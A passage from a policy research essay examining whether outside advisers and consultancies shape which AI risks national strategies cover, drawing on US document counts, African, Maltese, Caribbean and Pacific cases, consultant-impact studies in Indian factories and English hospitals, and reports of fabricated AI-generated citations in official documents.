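*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces both direct and indirect links between research articles and AI policy documents. A similar study of forecasts could supply the missing count and identify governments that took PwC's figure from another organisation's report rather than from PwC's own.

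A count of the strategies that quote these forecasts would still be weak evidence of influence, because quoting a forecast is easy and a minister who already wants rapid adoption will look for a large number to support it. The forecasts may matter more for how a strategy weighs benefits against harms, since a biological attack or loss of control over AI may look less important without a dollar figure.

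### How often US documents mention each risk

The largest count of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. It used an AI model to classify more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents from AGORA, the archive that lists Ghana's 2023 strategy as enacted. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) then analysed the 684 US federal documents among them whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

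The table matches their categories to the risk list as closely as possible. "Detailed" means a document sets out clear measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Item on the risk list | Closest category in the US count | Documents that mention it | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability failures | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Privacy | Compromise of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
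| AI-generated content and crime | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Influence and manipulation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons (severe) | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Bias | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Human autonomy | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9%) | 16 |
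| Loss of control (severe) | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Labour market impacts | Inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Market concentration | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 (3%) | 1 |

US documents do cover severe risks. More of them mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm than mention discrimination, and 123 mention another 2026 category, AI with dangerous capabilities. Far fewer mention loss of control. Coverage is thinnest on market concentration and environmental harm, with only three documents treating either in detail.

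The most common category is attacks on AI systems themselves, which 332 documents mention, almost three times the number that mention attackers who use AI, or weapons. BCG and JICA's playbook has a similar imbalance.

These numbers are weak evidence about other countries. The United States has many of the leading AI companies and a very large military, and 415 of the documents mention national security. The weapons category covers both the use and the development of weapons, so some documents may concern the armed forces rather than terrorists. Most of the documents are not strategies, and many are bills that Congress never passed.

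The AI model made mistakes too. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model tends to find coverage where there is none, and its *AI Governance Map* describes the count for one category, "governance failure", as too unreliable to use.

A risk's absence from a national strategy is also weaker evidence of a consultant's influence than it may seem. Kobie reports in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that when MIT researchers reviewed existing AI risk frameworks in 2024, none covered all 23 of the risk types then on their list, and the best covered 70%. If specialists who set out to list AI's risks leave some out, a ministry could easily do the same without a consultant's influence.

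### African strategies and the gap in safety

African strategies show more clearly what governments outside the main AI powers emphasise. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read strategies or policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14 texts, but their ratings for safety varied much more.

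| Prominence of safety | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Where safety did appear, it mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable AI. Kenya was a partial exception because its strategy discusses the power of technology platforms. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks, which could help officials identify risks that the strategy doesn't name.

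Ghana and Rwanda, the two countries with the best-documented outside help, score higher on safety than seven of the other 11. One would expect the opposite if their advisers had made safety a lower priority. But the comparison rests on only two countries, other governments on the list may also have had advisers, and Ghana's strategy still omits loss of control.

The ratings also depend on judgement. Iluobe and Selvan put Ethiopia's strategy in the second-highest group for safety, but elsewhere in the essay they list it among those of countries that focus much more heavily on adoption. They did not count each severe risk separately, so their table does not show how many African governments mention biological weapons.

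They doubt that poverty fully explains the pattern, since disinformation and job losses already affect African countries. They cite research suggesting that large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as priorities. That may be true, but they cannot test it with their method of reading public documents and speeches.

Antoine and Chalmers group Latin American and Asian countries by what their strategies emphasise, but they do not count risks. Neither region follows a single pattern. Brazil and Colombia are in the growth-oriented group, while Mexico is in the one that leans towards ethics and regulation, and Asian countries are just as divided.

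### How little the public could add

People outside government could in principle notice that a national AI strategy omits a risk and ask for it to be added. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) counted how many governments gave them the chance. Of the 69 governments in their sample, 43 had an AI strategy by October 2022. Only 18 tried to involve their citizens, 13 invited comments from anyone, and four (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) showed how comments had changed the text.

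In most countries, few people commented, and those who did usually knew a lot about AI already. Aaronson and Zable also cite a study by researchers at Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, which found that officials in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay asked for comments only late in the process. So even two of the four most responsive governments may have chosen the headings of their strategies before the public saw them.

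This makes the first draft more important, whoever writes it. If an adviser's outline omits a risk and the public never gets to comment, only officials and ministers can add it. However, some governments may have used comments without saying so, and the sample does not represent the world. The sample also comes from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, which Aaronson directs, and the Hub's entry for Mexico is wrong.

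### Who drafted each text?

None of these comparisons records who drafted each strategy. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) comes closest, with a table listing the agency that issued each of 14 strategies. But the issuing agency did not necessarily write the strategy, as Ghana's case shows.

The table also mixes different kinds of document. France's entry is a report that the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani wrote with a team at the prime minister's request. Canada's is a 2021 report by the Information and Communications Technology Council, a non-profit, although the Canadian government had published its own strategy in 2017. A researcher comparing these texts with ministries' strategies might mistake differences between authors for differences between countries.

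Some evidence suggests that priorities vary with the type of author. Tjondronegoro summarises a study in which Schiff compared 112 documents on AI ethics from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. The governments paid more attention to economic growth and unemployment, the non-governmental organisations covered the widest range of ethical topics, and the companies gave relatively high priority to social responsibility and trust.

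This suggests that a think tank might broaden a strategy that officials would have written more narrowly. It fits less well with the idea that companies mainly add talk of growth. But all these organisations wrote under their own names between 2016 and 2019, and a firm may write differently when a minister is paying for the document and will sign it.

### A study that could test advisers' influence

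The best available test of whether advisers shape national strategies would compare successive strategies from the same country. If advisers do shape the content, the list of risks should change more where governments switched advisers between strategies than where they kept the same one.

A researcher would first record who wrote each strategy, using contracts, acknowledgements, freedom of information requests and interviews. "No adviser" and "adviser unknown" should be separate categories, because many governments do not disclose whether they used one. The record should also distinguish an adviser who wrote the strategy from one who only ran a workshop.

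Next, two people who do not know which adviser was involved would mark each of the twelve risks on the list as absent from the strategy, named, or named with a measure to address it. They would count the three severe risks separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a more detailed five-point scale, from no consideration of a risk to a comprehensive framework for managing it. But it groups risks as technical, ethical or related to governance, so a policy could score well on all three without mentioning weapons. The researcher would need to apply the scale to each risk on the list instead.

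The basic calculation is simple:

Estimated effect = average change in countries that switched adviser − average change in countries that did not

Suppose countries that switched main advisers went from five risks to eight on average, while the others went from five to seven. The estimated effect of switching is (8 − 5) − (7 − 5), or one extra risk. We subtract the second group's increase because the release of ChatGPT probably made every government think of more risks, whoever was advising it. Ghana kept its main advisers, so it would belong in the second group, and its almost unchanged risk section would lower that group's average increase.

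An average can hide opposite effects, since one new adviser may add two risks while another removes two. The study should therefore also compare each change with the old and new advisers' templates. If governments that switch advisers tend to drop risks found only in the old template, that would be good evidence of narrowing. It would be evidence of widening if they tended to add risks found only in the new one.

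A new government may change its adviser and its priorities together, so the most useful cases would be those where the adviser left for an unrelated reason, such as a donor closing an aid programme in several countries at once. A researcher could also exclude every country where the ruling party changed between the two strategies.

There may be too few countries for a precise answer. Antoine and Chalmers found 56 with a main national strategy, and only some of those will have published two strategies and disclosed who helped with both. With about 20 usable countries, the study might detect advisers who replace half of a government's list, but it would probably miss one who removes a single risk.

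## Measured effects of consultants, and errors found in official reports

No published experiment appears to have tested how consultants affect AI policy. An experiment would avoid the main weakness of comparing national strategies, because chance, rather than a minister, would decide who got an adviser. It could also study individual officials instead of whole countries. A researcher could ask 200 officials to list the AI risks that a national strategy should cover, give half of them a consultancy's template and the other half a blank page, and compare the lists. This would show whether a template makes officials leave out risks they would otherwise have named, although a list written in an hour is very different from a strategy that ministers sign.

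The closest measurements of consultants' effects come from Indian textile plants, where consultants raised productivity, and English hospitals, where higher spending on consultants was associated with higher costs.

### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

Between 2008 and 2010, Bloom, Eifert and other economists worked with a large consulting firm to improve management at Indian companies that wove cotton fabric. They published the results in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The experiment involved 28 plants in 17 companies, which had an average of 270 employees each, according to a World Bank summary, *Do Management Interventions Last?*

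In the main comparison, 14 plants received the full advice and six served as controls. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each of the 20 plants. They then spent another four months at the 14 treated plants, helping managers record defects, maintain the looms on schedule and keep track of stock. The companies received the advice free, while the researchers paid a discounted price of about $75,000 per treated plant. A company would probably have paid about $250,000.

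Adopting the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventory. Within three years, the companies that received the advice had opened more plants. An earlier version of the paper (Bloom and colleagues, 2011) put the gain at 11%. The exact figure therefore depends on the method of calculation, but either gain is large.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the companies had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. This supports the view that advisers can widen what a client considers. Experienced owners had overlooked profitable practices that were common elsewhere, and a ministry could overlook an AI risk for the same reason.

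The follow-up study, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, reports that by 2017 the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still better managed and performed better than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same company, but few to other companies. Plants often dropped a practice because a manager had left or the directors had no time for it. A ministry could similarly lose what it learned from an adviser if the one official who knows how to test an AI model takes another job.

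The trial was small and tested advice on running a factory, where defects are easy to count. The researchers also chose the consultants, paid them and measured the results. The trial therefore shows what consultants can achieve under close supervision, which may be more than an ordinary client gets.

### Consultants in English hospitals

In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues studied almost all of England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals. Their data cover the four financial years from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The number of trusts fell from 128 to 120 over that period because some merged. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on management consultants.

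Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured efficiency mainly with an index that compares what each trust spends on treating its patients with the national average for the same mix of cases. A score of 100 is average, and 110 means costs are 10% higher. Trusts that spent more on consultants tended to have higher costs. Each extra £100,000 of consulting was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index and, on a second measure, about £880 in extra costs. For a trust with an average consulting bill, they calculate a loss of about £10,600 a year on top of the fees.

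These two estimates are inconsistent. Spending £1.2 million on consultants would add about 1.2 points to the index, meaning costs would be 1.2% higher. The average trust spent about £325 million a year in total, so 1.2% would be about £3.9 million, more than 300 times the other estimate of £10,600. The second measure was total spending per bed, so the £880 may be an amount per bed rather than per trust. The study is therefore better evidence that consultants did not save money than of how much they raised costs.

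Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether struggling hospital trusts hired more consultants, which could make consultants look harmful even if they had helped. They took account of each trust's efficiency in the previous year. They found that the previous year's consulting also predicted higher costs, and that a trust's efficiency did not predict how much it spent on consultants.

These tests make it less likely that high costs led trusts to hire consultants, but something else could have caused both. For example, a trust planning a new building may need a lot of advice and have higher costs for several years. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to have missed an important factor, because their main model explains nearly all the variation in efficiency. But the model includes the previous year's efficiency, which would predict this year's quite well by itself, so the close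 fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

Consulting spending is also a crude measure. Edward Haigh, who works for a firm that analyses the consulting industry, asked what the study counted as a management consultant, noting that people use "consulting" for many other kinds of work (Haigh, 2018, *Are management consultants really making the NHS worse?*). The hospitals' accounts excluded outsourcing and audits, but they put advice on strategy, reorganisation and finance under one heading.

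A minority of the trusts that spent heavily on consultants did become more efficient, according to the University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*. The researchers also looked for an improvement in patients' experience of their care, which might have justified higher costs, but found no significant effect.

### Does hiring consultants lead to hiring more consultants?

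The same team then asked why hospitals kept paying for advice that did not seem to save money. PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?* (2021), a summary of this work, reports that trusts that had used consultants heavily tended to use them more later, even when efficiency had not improved. It puts the loss of efficiency at 3.5% to 8%, depending on the measure, which is far more than £10,600 a year. Outsourcing and private financing of hospital buildings also had worse results when consultants advised on them.

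The trusts that used consultants most were not the worst performing, and they had relatively more managers, so neither desperation nor a shortage of managers easily explains the repeat contracts. The researchers suggest that consultants' high status, marketing and close relationships with clients may create demand, but say the precise reasons remain unclear. Some repeat contracts may reflect long projects, such as a hospital that takes five years to build and needs advice throughout. Others may reflect a wish to keep a supplier that knows the client's work, as with the UK institute's contract with Frontier Economics.

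In *Beyond hollowing out* (2023), Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues examined 125 hospitals over six years and found no sign that consulting reduced the number of managers. Hospitals with more managers used more consultants. This contradicts the simplest form of the argument in *The Big Con*, that governments hire consultants and let their own staff go, but it does not settle whether the managers who stay lose skills.

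Hospitals where a larger share of the managers worked as internal consultants, planning and running changes themselves, spent less on outside advice. These managers may do the work of a consultancy, or be better at spotting advice the hospital does not need. They also have a personal reason to keep competitors out. A government that wanted to depend less on AI consultants might therefore get more from hiring a few people who can write a strategy than from enlarging the whole ministry.

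### Economists in the ministries of poorer states

The ODI Fellowship is closer to government policy than factories or hospitals are. ODI, a British think tank, recruits economists and posts them to low- and middle-income countries, mostly to government ministries and agencies. The host government employs and manages them, so they answer to local officials more directly than consultants or most secondees do. About 50 governments and international organisations have taken part since 1963, according to ODI (2023). In January 2023 the scheme had 41 fellows in 18 countries, including eight in the Pacific island states of Vanuatu, Solomon Islands, Fiji and Tonga.

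The UK Foreign Office, which helps to fund the scheme, hired Ecorys, a research consultancy, to evaluate it. Ecorys' *Evaluation of the ODI Fellowship Scheme* (2021) explains that these governments often struggle to attract and keep specialists, which is the problem the scheme addresses. The evaluators, St Clair, Agusti Strid and colleagues, read programme documents, interviewed people, surveyed fellows and their supervisors, and studied four countries in more detail. They compared these sources to make their conclusions more reliable.

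Those methods are good for finding out what fellows do and whether their hosts value them. They are much weaker for measuring the fellows' effect on policy, because none compares ministries that had a fellow with similar ministries that asked for one but did not get one. Fellows have a reason to describe their work favourably, and supervisors may want another fellow. Ecorys also involved ODI and the Foreign Office throughout so that they would accept the findings as their own. This makes the two organisations more likely to act on the recommendations, but it also makes the evaluation less independent.

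The fellowship still tests whether it matters where an adviser works, which the hospital studies do not. A fellow who spends two years in a finance ministry can teach colleagues and see what happens to a recommendation, while a consultant who delivers a report in three months usually cannot. But a fellow may also become the only person who knows how to do the job. The most useful measure would be whether the ministry can still do the work a year after the fellow leaves, so evaluators would need to return then to check.

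### False references in reports by consultants and officials

Errors in published reports are also evidence of the quality of advice. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents. Chatbots can invent a convincing title and attribute it to a real researcher or journal, so a false reference often looks genuine until someone tries to find the source.

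| Document | Who wrote it | What was wrong | Who found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian review of welfare penalties, 2025 | Deloitte | Invented academic sources and a false court quotation | A university researcher | Corrected report and partial refund |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health workforce plan, 2025 | Deloitte | At least four false citations | A local news site | Deloitte promised corrections and defended its advice |
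| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | Department officials | At least six fictitious sources out of 67 | An organisation called Article One, then News24 | Withdrawal and two suspensions |
| South Africa's white paper on immigration, 2026 | Apparently department officials | More than 100 fabricated references | News24 | Two suspensions, but the department defended the policy |

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works. Deloitte published a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a model from OpenAI, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

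The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a plan to recruit and keep health workers. In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in the province, reported that the plan contained false citations. Deloitte said it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan.

The standard defence in such cases is that a few bad references do not affect the conclusions. That can be true if the authors reached their conclusions from other evidence and added the references later. But a client who paid for research may then reasonably wonder what the references were for and whether anyone did the research. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs used the same defence for its white paper on immigration, according to iAfrica. It pointed out that the false entries appeared only in a separate list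 and that the main text did not cite them.

### Who drafted South Africa's AI policy?

As far as public accounts show, officials at South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies drafted the AI policy. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the most detailed account of the department's explanation to parliament, mentions no consultancy or other outside drafter. iAfrica, citing the newspaper *Rapport*, reports that two senior officials had frequently posted on social media about their roles in developing the draft. The case therefore shows that a government can make the same kind of mistake without hiring a consultant.

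Cabinet cleared South Africa's draft AI policy for public comment in a decision dated 25 March 2026 that also covered a special sitting on 1 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The government published the draft on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment. On 24 April, Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, and News24 then reported the false references. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy. The withdrawal became official on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

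The origin of the false references is less clear. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told parliament in May that the two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy document without disclosing it. But she traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references in South Africa's policy had come from the Chilean document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way. Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that Malatsi also acknowledged a lack of disclosure about the use of AI in compiling the references.

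If the Chilean explanation is right, officials in this case also copied from another country without a consultant, and repeated the foreign text's mistakes. If that text had left out a risk, they could have missed it too, and checking the references would not have revealed the omission.

Malatsi accepted that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". According to ITWeb, he told MPs that the department had no process for detecting AI-generated text and that neither he nor his office checked each reference. MPs worried that the department was using the two officials as scapegoats. Their concern seems reasonable, since the document had also passed through internal review and Cabinet. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, noted that this was the second department in less than a week to suspend staff over fabricated references in a document that Cabinet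 had approved.

In response, Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to review the policy without pay and required them to declare conflicts of interest. The panel may challenge the department's positions, check the evidence and recommend changes, but officials will still write the text. When MPs asked whether this meant the government lacked the ability to develop AI policy itself, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't [have it]." He hopes officials will learn from the panel during the review.

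This arrangement avoids some of the problems with hiring a consultancy, because the experts have no fee at stake and officials keep practising the work. But unpaid experts have limited time, and the gaps they notice depend partly on who is on the panel. Malatsi said he had looked for a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity. Such a panel is more likely to notice that a draft omits cyberattacks than that it omits biological weapons.

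The rewrite has been slow. The department planned to take a new draft to Cabinet in November or December 2026 and publish it in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was aiming to take it to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). Writing a policy in-house also does not necessarily make the process easier for parliament to follow. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026).

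These cases cannot show whether consultants or officials make more mistakes. Nobody has checked a random sample of government reports written by each group, and journalists are more likely to look closely at an expensive report or at an AI policy that might contain errors made by AI. When errors are found, a government can demand its money back from a firm under its contract, whereas officials may face disciplinary hearings and a minister has to answer to parliament.

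### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

The consultants in India worked on practices that plant managers could see and measure, and they taught the managers to continue them. Some AI safety work could meet both conditions. For example, if an adviser trains officials to test models, the government can give the officials a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. It can repeat the test a year later to see whether they have kept the skill.

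The hospital studies suggest that having data is not enough. Hospitals had detailed cost data, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite the complaint that NHS organisations were unable or unwilling to evaluate the consultants they hired. In India, the researchers tracked the results closely. The difference in outcomes may come from this closer supervision or from the kind of advice, since fixing a loom is simpler than reorganising a hospital.

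A national AI strategy is more like the hospital reorganisation, and its results are even harder to measure, since a country without an AI disaster may just have been lucky. A client can judge whether the document arrived on time, reads well and satisfies the minister, but a document can do all three even if its list of risks is incomplete.

False references are among the easiest faults to find, because a reader needs only the document and a search engine. Yet in all four cases, outsiders found them after the government had published the document. A missing risk is harder to find, because the reader must already know that it belongs there. Malatsi told parliament that much of the South African draft's content had not faced significant challenge, but the public had only 16 days to read it before he withdrew it, and most of the attention went to the references.

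Officials can make omissions in an adviser's draft easier to see by listing the risks they expect before they read it, and by asking someone outside the project to do the same. Any listed risk missing from the draft would need an explanation. This would take a few days at most, and the officials' list would also record which risks the government had in mind before it saw the advice. The check would still miss any risk that none of them had thought of, which is most likely when the officials, the outsider and the adviser all learned about AI from the same sources.

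## What small states gain from outside advisers

Checking an adviser's draft against the officials' own list of risks takes only a few days, but a very small state may have nobody free to do it. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) leads AI policy in a country of a little over half a million people. It had 44 employees in 2025, up 37.5% from the year before, according to MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements*. Only about 16 held technical or specialised posts. The staff enforce the EU's AI Act in Malta and work on cybersecurity, data governance, a digital wallet, digital skills and support for startups. The AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office alone has more than 40 people.

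Malta is well staffed for a small state. The Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, have a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator, according to *When the framework doesn't fit* by Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of the territory's digital strategy taskforce. Elsewhere in the Caribbean, the officials who joined a regional task force on AI mostly work in telecoms regulation, broadcasting or government IT, so AI is probably an extra duty for them.

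One outside expert on a six-month contract could double the number of people working on AI in a small state's government. That is the best reason to hire one, but with so few staff, the government may have nobody who can check the expert's work.

### Malta mostly advised itself

Malta's government appointed a taskforce of entrepreneurs, academics, lawyers and technologists in November 2018 and launched its first AI strategy 11 months later. Many members came from outside government, but they lived in Malta and some stayed involved. The taskforce's chair, Wayne Grixti, now chairs the Malta Digital Innovation Authority.

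MDIA has led the revision since 2023. In that year's consultation papers, it lists its sources as local policies, other countries' strategies, the AI Act, industry trends, ethical frameworks and international guidance on assessing AI systems, and mentions no consultancy. A group of public and private experts, set up in 2023, also advised on the revision. Gavril Flores, a senior MDIA official, says in Who's *We want to be the most AI literate country in Europe* that the authority studied about 50 national strategies. Governments often pay consultancies to do this kind of benchmarking.

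The revision took much longer than the original. The public could comment on the draft from 20 November 2025 to 16 February 2026 (Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects, *Realignment of the National AI Strategy*, 2025), and MDIA has since published the final version (MDIA, *Strategy and Vision for AI in Malta 2030*). A consultancy might have finished sooner, but MDIA was also taking on responsibility for several new EU laws at the time, and its staff now know the strategy they have to carry out.

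Malta's first strategy named bias, privacy, cyber threats, political manipulation and job losses as risks. It also discussed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, but dismissed it as a subject for academics, think tanks and film producers, not policymakers. Few governments took loss of control seriously in 2019. Malta's taskforce had heard of the risk and deliberately set it aside, so its exclusion did not depend on an adviser hiding it.

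The revised strategy's five principles cover fairness, accountability, transparency with human oversight, safety, and privacy. MDIA's summary, *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment*, defines safety as "preventing harm and ensuring technical robustness". That definition could include all three severe risks, but the summary doesn't mention any of them. The full strategy may be more specific.

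Public comment may not have added much on risk. The Malta Chamber (2026), a business group, called the draft sound and said its main concerns were delivery and funding, not the strategic vision. Businesses have good reason to ask who will pay for 83 measures, but questions about biological weapons would have to come from others.

### Did Malta carry out 80% of its first strategy?

MDIA says that more than 80% of the measures in the 2019 strategy were "established, partially or fully executed". The 2024 figures in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* nearly support this claim, but they come from MDIA, so they are not an independent check.

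| Status in 2024 | Measures | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 39 | 54.2% |
| In progress | 18 | 25.0% |
| Still in planning, or obsolete | 15 | 20.8% |

Malta had therefore completed or started 57 of the 72 measures (79.2%). Starting one more would have raised the share to 80.6%, so the claim may well have been true by the time MDIA made it.

Others state the claim less carefully. In MDIA's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026), the chief executive describes "over 80% implementation", which sounds as if Malta had finished the work. Flores puts the figure at around 80% but includes measures that no longer apply. A fairer summary of the 2024 figures is that Malta had completed just over half of its plan after five years and started another quarter. The government has had the strategy evaluated, but the results are not public, according to the OECD.

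The cost is also unclear. The OECD's country report puts the central budget at about €2.5 million a year, excluding money for individual projects, while its policy database gives €3.5 million. Flores says Malta spent €5 million on research and €8 million on public sector projects. The Malta Chamber still complained of limited transparency about the new strategy's budget. None of these figures shows how much went to advisers.

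### The Caribbean had almost no strategies to narrow

As of early 2026, none of the 15 member states of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) had adopted a standalone AI strategy, according to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026). The Bahamas and Trinidad and Tobago were working on one. Most other members had not reported either preparing a strategy or completing an assessment of their readiness for AI.

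Jamaica had made the most progress. It set up a national AI task force in 2024, published a policy direction in 2025 and completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, which asks mainly about ethics, law, skills and infrastructure. The assessment probably helped Jamaica's officials decide what a national policy should cover. Antigua and Barbuda completed the same assessment but had no strategy adopted or in preparation. An assessment can help a government that already wants a policy, but it doesn't create the political will or provide the staff to write one. Jamaica also has a much larger population to draw on, nearly three million compared with about 100,000 in Antigua and Barbuda.

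Trinidad and Tobago created a ministry responsible for AI in 2025 and started a UNESCO assessment. UNDP has a regional AI programme with CARICOM from 2026 to 2030. The Caribbean AI Task Force says its interim report helped shape that programme, which would mean local advice influenced the outside adviser.

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, gave the task force one year to write recommendations for the whole region. The task force had more than 35 members from governments, regulators, universities, companies and international organisations. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies chaired it, and the head of Jamaica's AI task force was vice-chair. Most of its members kept working in the region after it finished in July 2026, which is an advantage over a foreign consultancy whose team leaves after the project.

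The task force had possible conflicts of interest, since one member was a vice-president at IBM, which sells AI systems, and another ran a US foundation. But the final report recommends open standards over proprietary systems and warns against dependence on foreign suppliers, so there is no obvious sign that the IBM member made the advice friendlier to vendors. The report opens with economic forecasts, including PwC's estimate that AI could add 5.4% to the GDP of Latin America and the Caribbean by 2030. Consultancies can therefore influence how a region presents AI without writing the report themselves.

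The task force warns against "copy-paste governance", meaning rules that match international principles on paper but don't work because nobody has the staff or money to apply them. For example, eleven CARICOM states have passed privacy laws, but only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica clearly have both a law in force and a working regulator. St Vincent and the Grenadines passed its law in 2003 but never brought it into force. A consultant could easily draft an AI law that also goes unenforced.

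### The Pacific had other priorities

No Pacific Island country had published a national AI strategy by 11 July 2025, according to the Devpolicy blog article *Bridging the divide* (2025). Fiji and Papua New Guinea were drafting theirs. Most governments in the region were still trying to improve basic digital services, which seems sensible for countries that also lack privacy and consumer protection laws.

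In their article, Hua and Brimble list bias, loss of privacy, online harms and AI's carbon footprint as risks for the region. They mention no severe risks. They want a regional facility that would give governments technical help with AI strategies, laws and training. Brimble chairs the board of the AI Asia Pacific Institute, which proposed the facility, so the article is partly an argument for the institute's own idea.

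The proposal would still address a shortage. When Devpolicy published the article, the Pacific had no regional body dedicated to AI, and most joint projects had been one-offs. Australia and the Asian Development Bank already fund work on responsible AI in the region. A permanent facility could employ specialists whom no single island government could afford, and have them return to a country when its rules needed updating.

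### A playbook written by small governments

If consultancies were the main reason that templates omit severe risks, a template written by governments should include those risks. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) offers a rough test. IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency and regulator, compiled it with Rwanda's technology ministry for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries.

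IMDA asked the forum's members what help they needed and built the playbook around their answers. Members reported shortages of money, data and AI specialists, and said their domestic markets were too small. Twenty-four countries contributed, including Fiji, Malta, Papua New Guinea, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago. The contributors also included Switzerland and Denmark, which have small populations but don't lack money or expertise.

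The table compares the playbook and the Caribbean task force's final report with the risk list, using the same labels as for the consultancies' guides.

| Risk | IMDA playbook, 2024 | Caribbean task force, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | With a measure | Named only |
| Influence and manipulation | With a measure | With a measure |
| Cyberattacks (severe if large) | Named only | Named only |
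| Biological and chemical weapons (severe) | Absent | Absent |
| Reliability failures | With a measure | With a measure |
| Loss of control (severe) | Absent | Named only |
| Labour market impacts | With a measure | With a measure |
| Human autonomy | Absent | Named only |
| Bias | With a measure | With a measure |
| Privacy | With a measure | With a measure |
| Market concentration | Absent | With a measure |
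| Environmental harm | With a measure | Named only |

The playbook covers eight of the twelve risks, compared with five in the BCG and JICA playbook. It suggests awareness campaigns about scams, free tools for testing AI systems, and technology suppliers that use less energy. It does not cover weapons or loss of control. Its only mention of research on "safety and alignment", the field that tries to keep AI systems acting as people intend, is as one item in a description of Singapore's own framework.

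No consultancy is credited with the playbook, so commercial advisers can't be the only reason that such guides omit severe risks. Small governments may not have asked about them. The playbook still involves some self-interest, because the testing tools it describes, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, come from Singapore.

Rwanda's part in the playbook also shows how hard it is to find advice that no outsider has influenced. The Future Society and Germany's development agency had helped Rwanda with its AI policy, which the playbook cites. In another of the playbook's examples, Rwanda adapted a World Economic Forum framework for medical chatbots to suit a local problem when it launched a service to help nurses decide which patients to treat first.

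### A first list of risks, more often than a shorter one

Most Caribbean and Pacific governments had no published list of AI risks for an adviser to narrow, so the realistic comparison is usually with having no list. On the available evidence, outside advisers gave many of these states their first list.

The Caribbean report is the best example of what small states gain from outside advisers. It names 11 of the 12 risks, but it would have named fewer without the work of a UN scientific panel on AI, because four of them (cyberattacks, loss of control, human autonomy and environmental harm) appear only in a table that summarises that work. Counting some of these four as named is generous. Loss of control, for instance, is included on the basis of a reference to "emergent autonomous agentic behaviours", meaning AI systems that start to act on their own in unexpected ways.

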